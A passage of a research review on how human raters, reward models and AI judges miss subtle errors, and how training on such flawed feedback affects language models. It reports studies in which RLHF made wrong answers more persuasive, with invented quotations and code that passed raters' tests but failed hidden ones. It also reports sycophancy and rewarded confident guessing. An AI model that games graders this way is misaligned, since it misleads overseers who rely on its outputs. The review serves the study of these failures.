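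Participants could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle. The researchers randomly set it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. In the first study, a laboratory study of 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with access were also more confident than those without (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

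When people did consult the chatbot, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Treating "followed" as "accepted" gives a J for each condition in the three main studies:

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no time limit | 20% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25% | 20% | 0.06 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% | −0.05 |
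| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.08 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 42% | 8% | 0.35 |

These numbers probably overstate how often people follow bad advice, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that many would have given anyway. Anyone who thought of 10 cents and then read 10 cents counts as having followed bad advice. The drop from 46% to 32% is better evidence, because it means that some people who would have solved a puzzle on their own failed to when they were offered a wrong answer.

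The difference between the timed and untimed groups in how well they told right advice from wrong was small enough to be chance. This matters because J was negative under time pressure, and in theory a J below zero makes training reward the error. The 30-second limit most clearly affected people's own reasoning. Accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot fell from 47% to 33%, so hurried readers less often have a correct answer of their own to check the chatbot's against.

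In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice twice as often as the others, without becoming more suspicious of right advice. Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with the feedback, so it is unclear which caused the improvement. Developers can copy the bonus more easily than the feedback, because immediate feedback requires a gold label, and developers hire raters largely for work that does not have one.

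### Expert readers of human writing

Medical journals have measured how many errors their own reviewers miss. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report mentioned two of the eight on average.

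Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect*, gave 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training between papers, which helped only slightly.

The reviewers' detection rate, between 25% and 33%, is about the same as the programmers' rate for silent defects in their first round. The comparison is rough, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest, and reviewers may not report every problem they notice. Still, these were specialists doing untimed work on other specialists' writing, so any difficulty that AI text adds comes on top of an already high rate of missed errors.

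Doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients are in a similar position, except that the mistakes could reach a patient. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilot projects nearly all drafts needed editing before clinicians sent them. This suggests that clinicians put effort into reviewing the drafts, but it is little evidence of how many errors they caught. An edit may shorten a reply or change its tone and leave a wrong dose in place, so counting edits can't replace planting errors and checking how many are caught.

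### Whether polish itself hides errors

The crowding-out and selection claims both matter more if polish makes people less likely to notice a mistake. Psychologists have some reason to expect this. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to call the easy-to-read statements true. The usual explanation is that people take ease of processing as a sign of familiarity, and familiarity as a sign of truth.

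*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language models that act as people in social simulations. It uses "fluency fallacy" to mean evaluators' failure to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when both come with a fluent justification. It links this failure to research on automation, in which people judge an articulate system to be more competent.

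Conversational style may have a similar effect. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it sounded more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. But someone who trusts a chatbot may still notice errors, such as percentages that do not add up.

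Colours and trivia are also very different from a ten-page report. Ease of reading should matter most when people have no better basis for judgment, as with the location of a town they have never heard of. A rater who has opened the spreadsheet does not need to rely on how the sentence feels. If this is right, a rater who recalculates the figure can still find the wrong denominator, but polished writing may make recalculating seem unnecessary.

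The programming study contains slight evidence of this, although test results reassured people there, rather than language. One participant said of the automatic checks and their own test runs, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Passing a check is evidence only about what the check tests, as the instructions had said.

None of the three experiments on AI outputs varied the polish while keeping the error the same. They show that people miss many errors in fluent work, but people might miss just as many in clumsy work. To isolate the effect of polish, a researcher would need to put the same wrong denominator into a plain report and a polished one, do the same with the right denominator, and compare J for the plain and polished reports. If polish made raters accept more reports, whether right or wrong, J might hardly change. Training would then reward polish itself without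 weakening the pressure against the error.

### How far the results carry over to paid raters

The programmers and puzzle-solvers were trying to complete tasks, not grade responses. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) warn that researchers often conflate whether people suspect a response, whether they check it, and whether they use it. Shaw and Nave measured use. Dong and colleagues measured something close to suspicion, while Dissanayake and colleagues recorded both the checks and the final result. A training signal depends on the verdict a rater records, which matches none of these exactly. A user may accept a doubtful answer because finding a better one takes too long, whereas a rater can express the same doubt just by choosing the other answer.

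Participants in these experiments judged one output at a time. Raters who compare two outputs could catch more errors, because a disagreement between the outputs shows them where to look. If one report on a survey gives a renewal rate of 48% and another gives 60%, the rater knows that at least one is wrong. This does not work if the model makes the same mistake in both reports. For example, if it always divides by the total number of returned surveys, the two rates will match.

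Other differences make errors harder for raters to catch. The participants often had a small piece of work that they could examine completely, such as a single function or a puzzle of two or three sentences. A rater may face a long report, a large codebase or a subject they have never studied, with many other tasks waiting. The programming participants could also run the code, whereas a rater with only the finished text would first have to find the data behind it.

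Tests with planted errors could overestimate or underestimate how many natural errors people catch. An experimenter usually inserts a mistake into otherwise sound work, which can create inconsistencies that readers notice, such as a wrong figure beside a correct chart. A model that makes the mistake itself will often repeat it throughout. But natural errors can also come in clusters, and one obvious error may prompt a reader to check the rest.

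Researchers choose which errors to plant partly by whether they can prove them wrong. This excludes many of the mistakes that worry people most, such as misleading emphasis, a missing caveat, or a false claim that few people know enough to recognize. The meiosis error was found only because the AI judge flagged it. Wen and colleagues instead tested evaluators on mistakes that models had made themselves, before and after RLHF.

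### Rare errors and better models

Errors were common in all these experiments. A third of the programming functions had a silent defect and another third failed visibly. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of 120 scores, and about half of the chatbot's puzzle answers were wrong. A good model makes errors much less often on routine work, and strong evidence from other fields shows that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

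People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see.

The effect also appears among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later examined the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

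There are two main explanations for why people miss more errors when errors are rare, and they have different consequences for training. People may become more reluctant to report an error, which reduces false alarms as well as detections, or they may stop looking sooner. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues fitted the first explanation best. When targets were rare, people could tell them from non-targets about as well as when targets were common, but they needed more evidence before reporting one.

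The experts in EduPanel caught 44% of errors with 10% false alarms. Suppose that rarer errors only made them more reluctant to object, lowering false alarms to 2% without changing their ability to distinguish right from wrong. The standard model of such judgments represents the evidence for right and wrong outputs as two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under that model, detection would fall to about 18%, and J would fall from 0.34 to 0.16.

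How much this weakens training depends on the algorithm. If 5% of outputs are wrong and developers use the experts' verdicts directly as rewards, the standard deviation of the rewards falls from about 0.32 to 0.16. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the rescaled gap between right and wrong outputs barely changes, from 1.06 to 0.96. The experts catch far fewer errors, but they also reject far fewer correct outputs, and rescaling gives each remaining rejection a larger effect. An algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation would lose half of the training pressure against errors. If raters also stop looking sooner, they miss more errors without rejecting fewer correct outputs, and rescaling can't make up for that.

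Choosing between two answers should remove some of raters' reluctance to call an answer wrong, because they only have to prefer one. But it doesn't stop them from checking less carefully when they rarely find errors. A rater who has compared fifty pairs without finding a wrong number may well decide the fifty-first on style.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve AI users. One said they had checked an AI system's work at first and stopped once it proved reliable. In the experiment, programmers repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure made people more alert and that one success was enough to undo that effect.

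Only six people in that comparison had a correct task in between, and fading alertness does not fully explain the result. Participants repaired about 39% of the silent defects that came before a round's visible failure. If their alertness had simply returned to normal, they should have repaired roughly 39% here too, not 9%. Chance or the difficulty of particular tasks probably accounts for part of the gap, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the task.

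So detection may well fall as models improve, but none of these experiments tested this by varying the error rate. A developer can also raise the share of errors raters see by choosing harder prompts or mixing in outputs from weaker models. In visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep catching rare targets afterwards.

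The mix of errors may matter as much as their number. Training removes broken tables much faster than wrong denominators, and a broken table may prompt a rater to open the spreadsheet. As visible errors disappear, raters could therefore catch fewer subtle ones, even if the subtle ones are no better hidden than before. Researchers could test this by planting the same wrong denominators in two batches of reports, one with many broken tables and one with none. If raters caught fewer wrong denominators in the batch without broken tables, part of any later fall in detection would come from raters' expectations, whereas the selection claim attributes the fall to errors becoming better hidden.

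## What preference choices and automated graders penalise in practice

An error that a rater notices lowers the training score only if the rater counts it against the output. A rater comparing two survey reports might see that one has the wrong denominator and still choose it, because the other rambles and has no summary. The training pressure against an error therefore depends on both how visible it is and how heavily raters penalise it. Researchers have estimated the size of this penalty for human raters, reward models and AI judges.

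### What a factual error costs with human raters

An early study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), used two groups of crowdworkers to assess 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these outputs and people wrote the rest. One group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked. The other group marked which of ten kinds of error each output contained, such as a false statement, repetition or a refusal to answer a reasonable request.

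A regression then estimated how far the overall score fell when each kind of error was present. The score fell most for refusals, and much less for false statements and for details that misrepresented the user's own text.

False statements may have lowered overall scores only slightly because the people giving those scores didn't notice them, or because they noticed and didn't mind much. The first explanation is plausible because the researchers had asked only the error-checkers to look facts up. The error-checkers also gave overall scores after checking, and their scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the other group's did. This suggests that people penalise more errors when they have just looked for them.

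But someone who dislikes an output may also find more errors in it, which would produce the same pattern. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they showed crowdworkers responses that a model had written for a different prompt. They marked more false statements in these responses, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

Training pushes only weakly against an error if raters miss it, or if they notice it but give it little weight. Raters need more time, tools or expertise in the first case, and different instructions about what to reward in the second.

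### Confident answers and long ones

The same study tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively and collected another 1,500 outputs. They then carefully checked 300 of these themselves to estimate how many false statements the crowdworkers had missed.

| Instruction to the model | Outputs that crowdworkers marked as false | Outputs that researchers marked as false |
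|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most errors in the authoritative outputs, where the crowdworkers counted the fewest. If every output the crowdworkers marked was wrong, they found roughly 57% of the faulty cautious outputs, 21% of the faulty ordinary ones and 9% of the faulty authoritative ones.

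Those percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs for each instruction and were testing their own hypothesis. The instructions also changed what the models wrote, not just how they wrote it. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the errors may have differed too. A cleaner test would put the same error into both a cautious and a confident answer.

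Raters also liked confidence. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious outputs got the lowest scores. Longer outputs scored better too, until they began to repeat themselves. Training on these scores would reward a model for sounding sure and writing at length, whether or not it made more mistakes.

Hosking and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF. At a given level of rated quality, its outputs were more assertive than those of Command 52B, which Cohere tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The models also differ in size, training data and other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that RLHF caused the difference. It does show that an answer can score well while sounding less certain.

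### When the wrong answer is the convincing one

A more direct test of the penalty for errors is to compare a persuasive wrong answer with a correct one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test for sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with a user ahead of accuracy.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from human preference data published by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature helped a response win. Truthfulness helped, but matching the user's beliefs also helped and was consistently among the best predictors. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins 56% of the time has a score advantage of only about 0.24.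 GPT-4 presumably missed some subtle errors when it labelled truthfulness, so raters may have cared about the truth somewhat more than this analysis suggests.

Next, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They compared responses that corrected the user without explanation, responses that corrected the user and explained why, and responses that agreed with the user convincingly. To make the wrong responses persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

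The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred a convincing wrong response to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the wrong response 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so on the hard ones they were often comparing two arguments they could not check.

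A further experiment helps separate the grader's failure from the model's. The researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions, and had a grader pick the best one. A perfect grader found a truthful response for about 75% of the misconceptions, while the Claude 2 reward model picked one for only about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the model had produced a truthful response that the reward model did not pick.

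Raters' choices may not be the only source of sycophancy. The researchers found that it was already present when reinforcement learning on Claude 2 began, and that this training made some forms more common. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed 13 versions of open models through their training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent after pre-training alone but present in every post-trained version. Post-training includes learning from example answers as well as from preferences, so this result alone doesn't show which of the two caused the behaviour.

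### How reward models exaggerate raters' tastes

Reward models learn from people's choices, but they can end up scoring polish higher than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote each answer to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both answers in the pair had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

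The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, usually because they preferred the technical or vague answer and people did not. They disagreed least on lists, about 15% of the time. AI judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

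The researchers traced some of this to small imbalances in the training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list or similar structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

A slight preference in the data can become a consistent one. If jargon is the only difference between two answers, a 54.4% win rate for the one with jargon corresponds to a score gap of about 0.18. The gap is small, but the answer with jargon scores higher every time. The equivalent gap for structure is about 0.64. In the earlier example where raters noticed a wrong denominator 20% of the time, fixing it raised the score by only 0.4, so a model would gain more by adding a list. This comparison probably overstates the effect of lists, since structured answers in real data may also be better in other ways.

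Vagueness matters most for subtle errors. A report that says "many customers plan to renew" contains no wrong percentage for a grader to find. If reward models also prefer such statements, training can remove errors by removing the claims that could be checked, which makes the report less useful but no less accurate. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' disagreement with people to 32.5% by training them on extra pairs in which the polished version lost, so part of the bias is easy to correct, though much of it is harder to remove.

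### How firm the choices are

These analyses assume that a rater's choice reflects a considered view of the two outputs. Wu (2026) tested this assumption in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty raters picked the better of two AI responses and then explained why. On four trials per rater, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. The raters missed 91% of these swaps.

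In one case, a rater chose a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The response swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, but the rater praised that response as specific and accurate.

The result suggests that many choices rest on a general impression, which an error such as a wrong denominator is unlikely to affect. A rater who had chosen a response for a particular fact in it should have noticed when that fact disappeared. This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, and real rating platforms don't swap responses. The raters also saw only one response on the second page, so they had to remember what the other had contained.

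Wu also reversed a share of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that developers could easily overlook. The score gap between better and worse responses was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. As the labels got noisier, the scores depended more on response length, and the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39 when the labels were pure noise.

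Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing them on the easiest 30% did little damage. Most raters would find it hard to tell apart two reports that differ only in a denominator. Labelling mistakes concentrated among such hard pairs could therefore do more harm than you would expect from the overall error rate.

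On questions of value, raters may have no firm view to record. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Unlike a question of value, a renewal rate has a correct answer whatever anyone prefers, so inconsistent verdicts on it are more likely to mean that raters didn't check it than that they had no opinion.

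### Whether automated graders can tell right from subtly wrong

Test suites sometimes pass wrong programs, and models can learn to game rubrics. A more basic test of reward models and AI judges is whether they prefer a correct answer to a version with one subtle error, regardless of style.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of how style affects automated graders' ability to pick the right answer. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. Each response comes in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. The right response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong one in the normal comparisons, and the plainer style in the hard comparisons.

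In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition, in which something is in two states at once. One reward model scored this answer 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's scores predict that raters would choose the padded wrong answer over the right one about 54% of the time.

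In 2024, a leading reward model picked the right answer in only 46.6% of the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. Scores have risen a lot since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* introduced a family of reward models trained on much more carefully selected data, and the results from its smaller models point to that selection as the source of the improvement.

| Reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
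|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 billion | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

All four models do about equally well when style favours the right answer, but the larger ones do much better when it favours the wrong one, which suggests that they rely less on style and more on content. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that another 8-billion-parameter model in the family, built on Meta's Llama, averages 92.8% over the three kinds of comparison. Even with perfect scores on the easy and normal comparisons, that average requires at least 78% on the hard ones. Reward models can therefore choose the right answer despite misleading length and formatting, at least on errors of the kind in this test.

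High scores on one test don't carry over completely to others. *Skill-RM* also compares the Llama-based model with other graders on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The Llama-based model scored 80.0% and the best grader scored 85.2%, so even the best grader preferred the wrong answer about one time in seven.

Correcting a bias towards length can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, and made the correct solutions much longer without changing the answers. An older reward model became more likely to choose the correct solution when it was longer. Several newer ones became less likely to choose it, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution. The newer models' developers had selected training data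 to remove the preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected. A model trained with such a grader might leave out working that would help a reader find a mistake.

### Which errors AI judges overlook

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between kinds of error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, asked seven AI judges to compare correct answers with versions that contained one planted error. Some errors were invented facts and some were reversed arguments. Others claimed too much or left out an important qualification. Most judges scored above 90% on most kinds of error in the full set, so the researchers also built a harder set of 139 pairs. Four of the judges show the pattern on the harder set:

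| Judge | All errors | Invented facts | Missing qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge overall, chose the answer with the missing qualification more often than the complete one, so it scored below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini was much weaker overall but did better than Sonnet on omissions. It usually chose the answer with an invented fact over the one without it.

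One possible explanation is that some judges prefer more detailed answers and others prefer cleaner ones. A preference for detail helps a judge catch omissions but makes it more likely to accept invented details, and a preference for cleaner answers has the opposite effect. If so, part of a judge's apparent skill at finding one kind of error is a preference that happens to favour the answer without that error.

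The result on omissions resembles the survey example, in which the correct report mentions that 200 customers left the question blank and the other gives a single figure. A judge that prefers the cleaner version would train a model to drop the caveat. But the harder set has only 30 omissions, so the true figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could plausibly be between 23% and 52%. The scores also depend heavily on which model wrote the errors, and all seven judges are older than the strongest current models.

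Padding the wrong answer had a large effect on some judges. On a separate set of difficult pairs, Llama-3.3-70B judged both the plain and polished versions correctly 74% of the time, but both the plain version and the one with a padded wrong answer only 32% of the time. The researchers chose these pairs because at least one judge got them wrong, so ordinary pairs would show smaller effects.

Using several judges may help less than developers expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that frontier judges are more accurate than open-weight ones on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, but tend to make the same mistakes. Errors by judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for two Gemini judges. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A panel of frontier judges can therefore agree on a wrong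 answer, and a model that learns to fool one has a good chance of fooling the rest.

### Judging research proposals

The tests so far pair a right answer with a wrong one, but much of the work that developers want AI judges to grade has no right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge AI safety research. It compares the models' choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs of proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the test includes only pairs on which they felt strongly.

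Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The gold label is also weaker than in a test with planted errors, because experts can be wrong about which research will turn out well. A model that disagrees with them has not necessarily made a mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, a developer who used such a judge to reward research proposals would be rewarding something only loosely related to what experts value, and a flaw that experts consider serious might not lower the model's reward.

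### Errors that cost nothing even when the grader sees them

A grader can also detect every wrong answer without discouraging the model from guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such grading is a major reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is unsure loses nothing by guessing and may gain a point.

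This fault lies in the score the scoring rule gives the honest alternative, not in a failure to see errors. It can occur even when the grader is perfect, with a J of 1, so better detection would not help.

Suppose the survey file doesn't explain what a blank means, and the model is 70% sure that it means the customer skipped the question, which would make the renewal rate 60%. A correct figure scores 1, while a wrong figure scores 0, as does writing that the file doesn't settle the matter. Reporting 60% therefore has an expected score of 0.7, so the model does better by giving the figure than by saying the file is unclear. This would be true even if it were only 5% sure.

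Subtracting points for wrong answers changes this. The table gives the expected score for answering, and "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | 30% sure | 70% sure | 90% sure | Answering pays when the model is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | at all likely to be right |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | more than 50% sure |
| 3 | −1.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 | more than 75% sure |

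If developers want a model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*, the right penalty for a wrong answer is t / (1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that a model can answer or abstain accordingly. Their proposal is mainly for the well-known tests that developers compete on, since a company whose model abstains when unsure will otherwise fall in the rankings.

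Where errors are hard to see, changing the scoring rule is a poor substitute for checking the work, because a penalty works only if the grader catches wrong answers. Suppose the earlier grader, which accepts 95% of correct reports and 80% of those with a wrong denominator, gives one point for each report it accepts and subtracts three for each it rejects. A report with a wrong denominator then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, more than the zero for admitting doubt. The penalty would have to exceed four points before such a report averaged below zero, and the correct reports that the grader occasionally rejects would lose the same amount.

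Scoring that encourages guessing helps explain errors on questions that the model can't answer reliably. The wrong answer may be a capability error, but the model can avoid presenting it as certain if it can tell that it is unsure. This scoring doesn't explain careless errors, such as a wrong denominator that the model could have got right by counting the blanks. A grader that detects wrong answers already penalises those, because a right answer scores one and a wrong one zero.

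Reinforcement learning can reward even rare lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly and writes sixteen answers to one question, there is a 56% chance that at least one is right. A correct answer scores higher than the wrong ones, so training makes it more likely. If every guess is wrong, all sixteen answers score zero and the algorithm does nothing to discourage guessing.

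Human preferences can make the incentive worse, because admitting doubt may score lower than a wrong answer rather than the same. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered ratings more than false statements did. Reward models have a similar bias. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers, and all five reward models preferred a plain wrong answer to a wrong answer with that phrase. When the phrase was in the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6%. A good grader might reasonably prefer a correct answer without the hedge, but preferring a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one gives the model being trained a reason to hide its doubts.

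## Training experiments with feedback that misses errors

To learn whether a grader's blind spots cause errors, researchers must train a model on flawed scores and count its errors against a gold label. Wen and colleagues did this for RLHF, with human raters judging outputs from before and after training. Their results appear to strongly support the selection claim.

### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

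The experiments used two tasks. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

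The experiments trained Llama 2 7B on the reading task, in separate runs with two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. Deepseek-Coder 7B was trained on the programming task. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

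Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers, with the passage in view and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Training score | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
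|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three runs, although the outputs were barely more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, raters became less accurate than chance. With the general one, about half the answers were right, so the raters' J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04.

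The raters worked at least as hard after training as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters, not just a few gullible ones, made more errors after training (71% to 90%, depending on the run).

The wrong outputs also changed with training. Before training, arguments for a wrong answer often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent and backed the answer with invented or selective quotations. Wrong programs had failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training they often passed every test the rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to recognize as wrong.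 The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled conditions.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less than under the flawed scores. This suggests that the flaws in the scores, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made errors more convincing. The control is less clean for reading than for programming, because in reading it rewarded only the choice of answer and not how persuasive the argument was. The arguments therefore stayed weak, and raters often answered that they were unsure, which counted as rejecting the answer.

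### A reading task without the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. First, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. Second, the model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 89% of these shortened passages did not contain enough to settle the question.

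In the survey example, this would be like asking a model for the renewal rate while withholding most of the spreadsheet, then having someone who can't see any of it grade the report. The model could improve its score only by writing more persuasively. Its wrong answers in the experiment were mostly capability errors, because it could not have recovered the missing text by being more careful.

With the general reward model, the critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the training score rose while accuracy slipped. Their trained models also gave the same letter about 98% of the time instead of choosing between the answers. The critics then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, which required a newer model that could handle longer texts, Llama 3.1 8B. They also made the model reason before choosing and rewrote the reward model's instructions.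 With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training score increased.

The critics had changed several things at once, so they reran the new setup with the passages cut. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn. The slight fall in accuracy in the original experiment must have depended on the older model or the prompts, which the critics did not test separately.

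They also did not repeat the study with human raters. This is a large gap, because a model can be right more often while its remaining mistakes become more persuasive. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task either.

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward was flawed by design. They said that withholding the passage imitated a person with no time to check a long source, and that they had never rewarded or prompted the model to deceive the human raters. They added that popular training software often cuts long texts short. They accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended deception.

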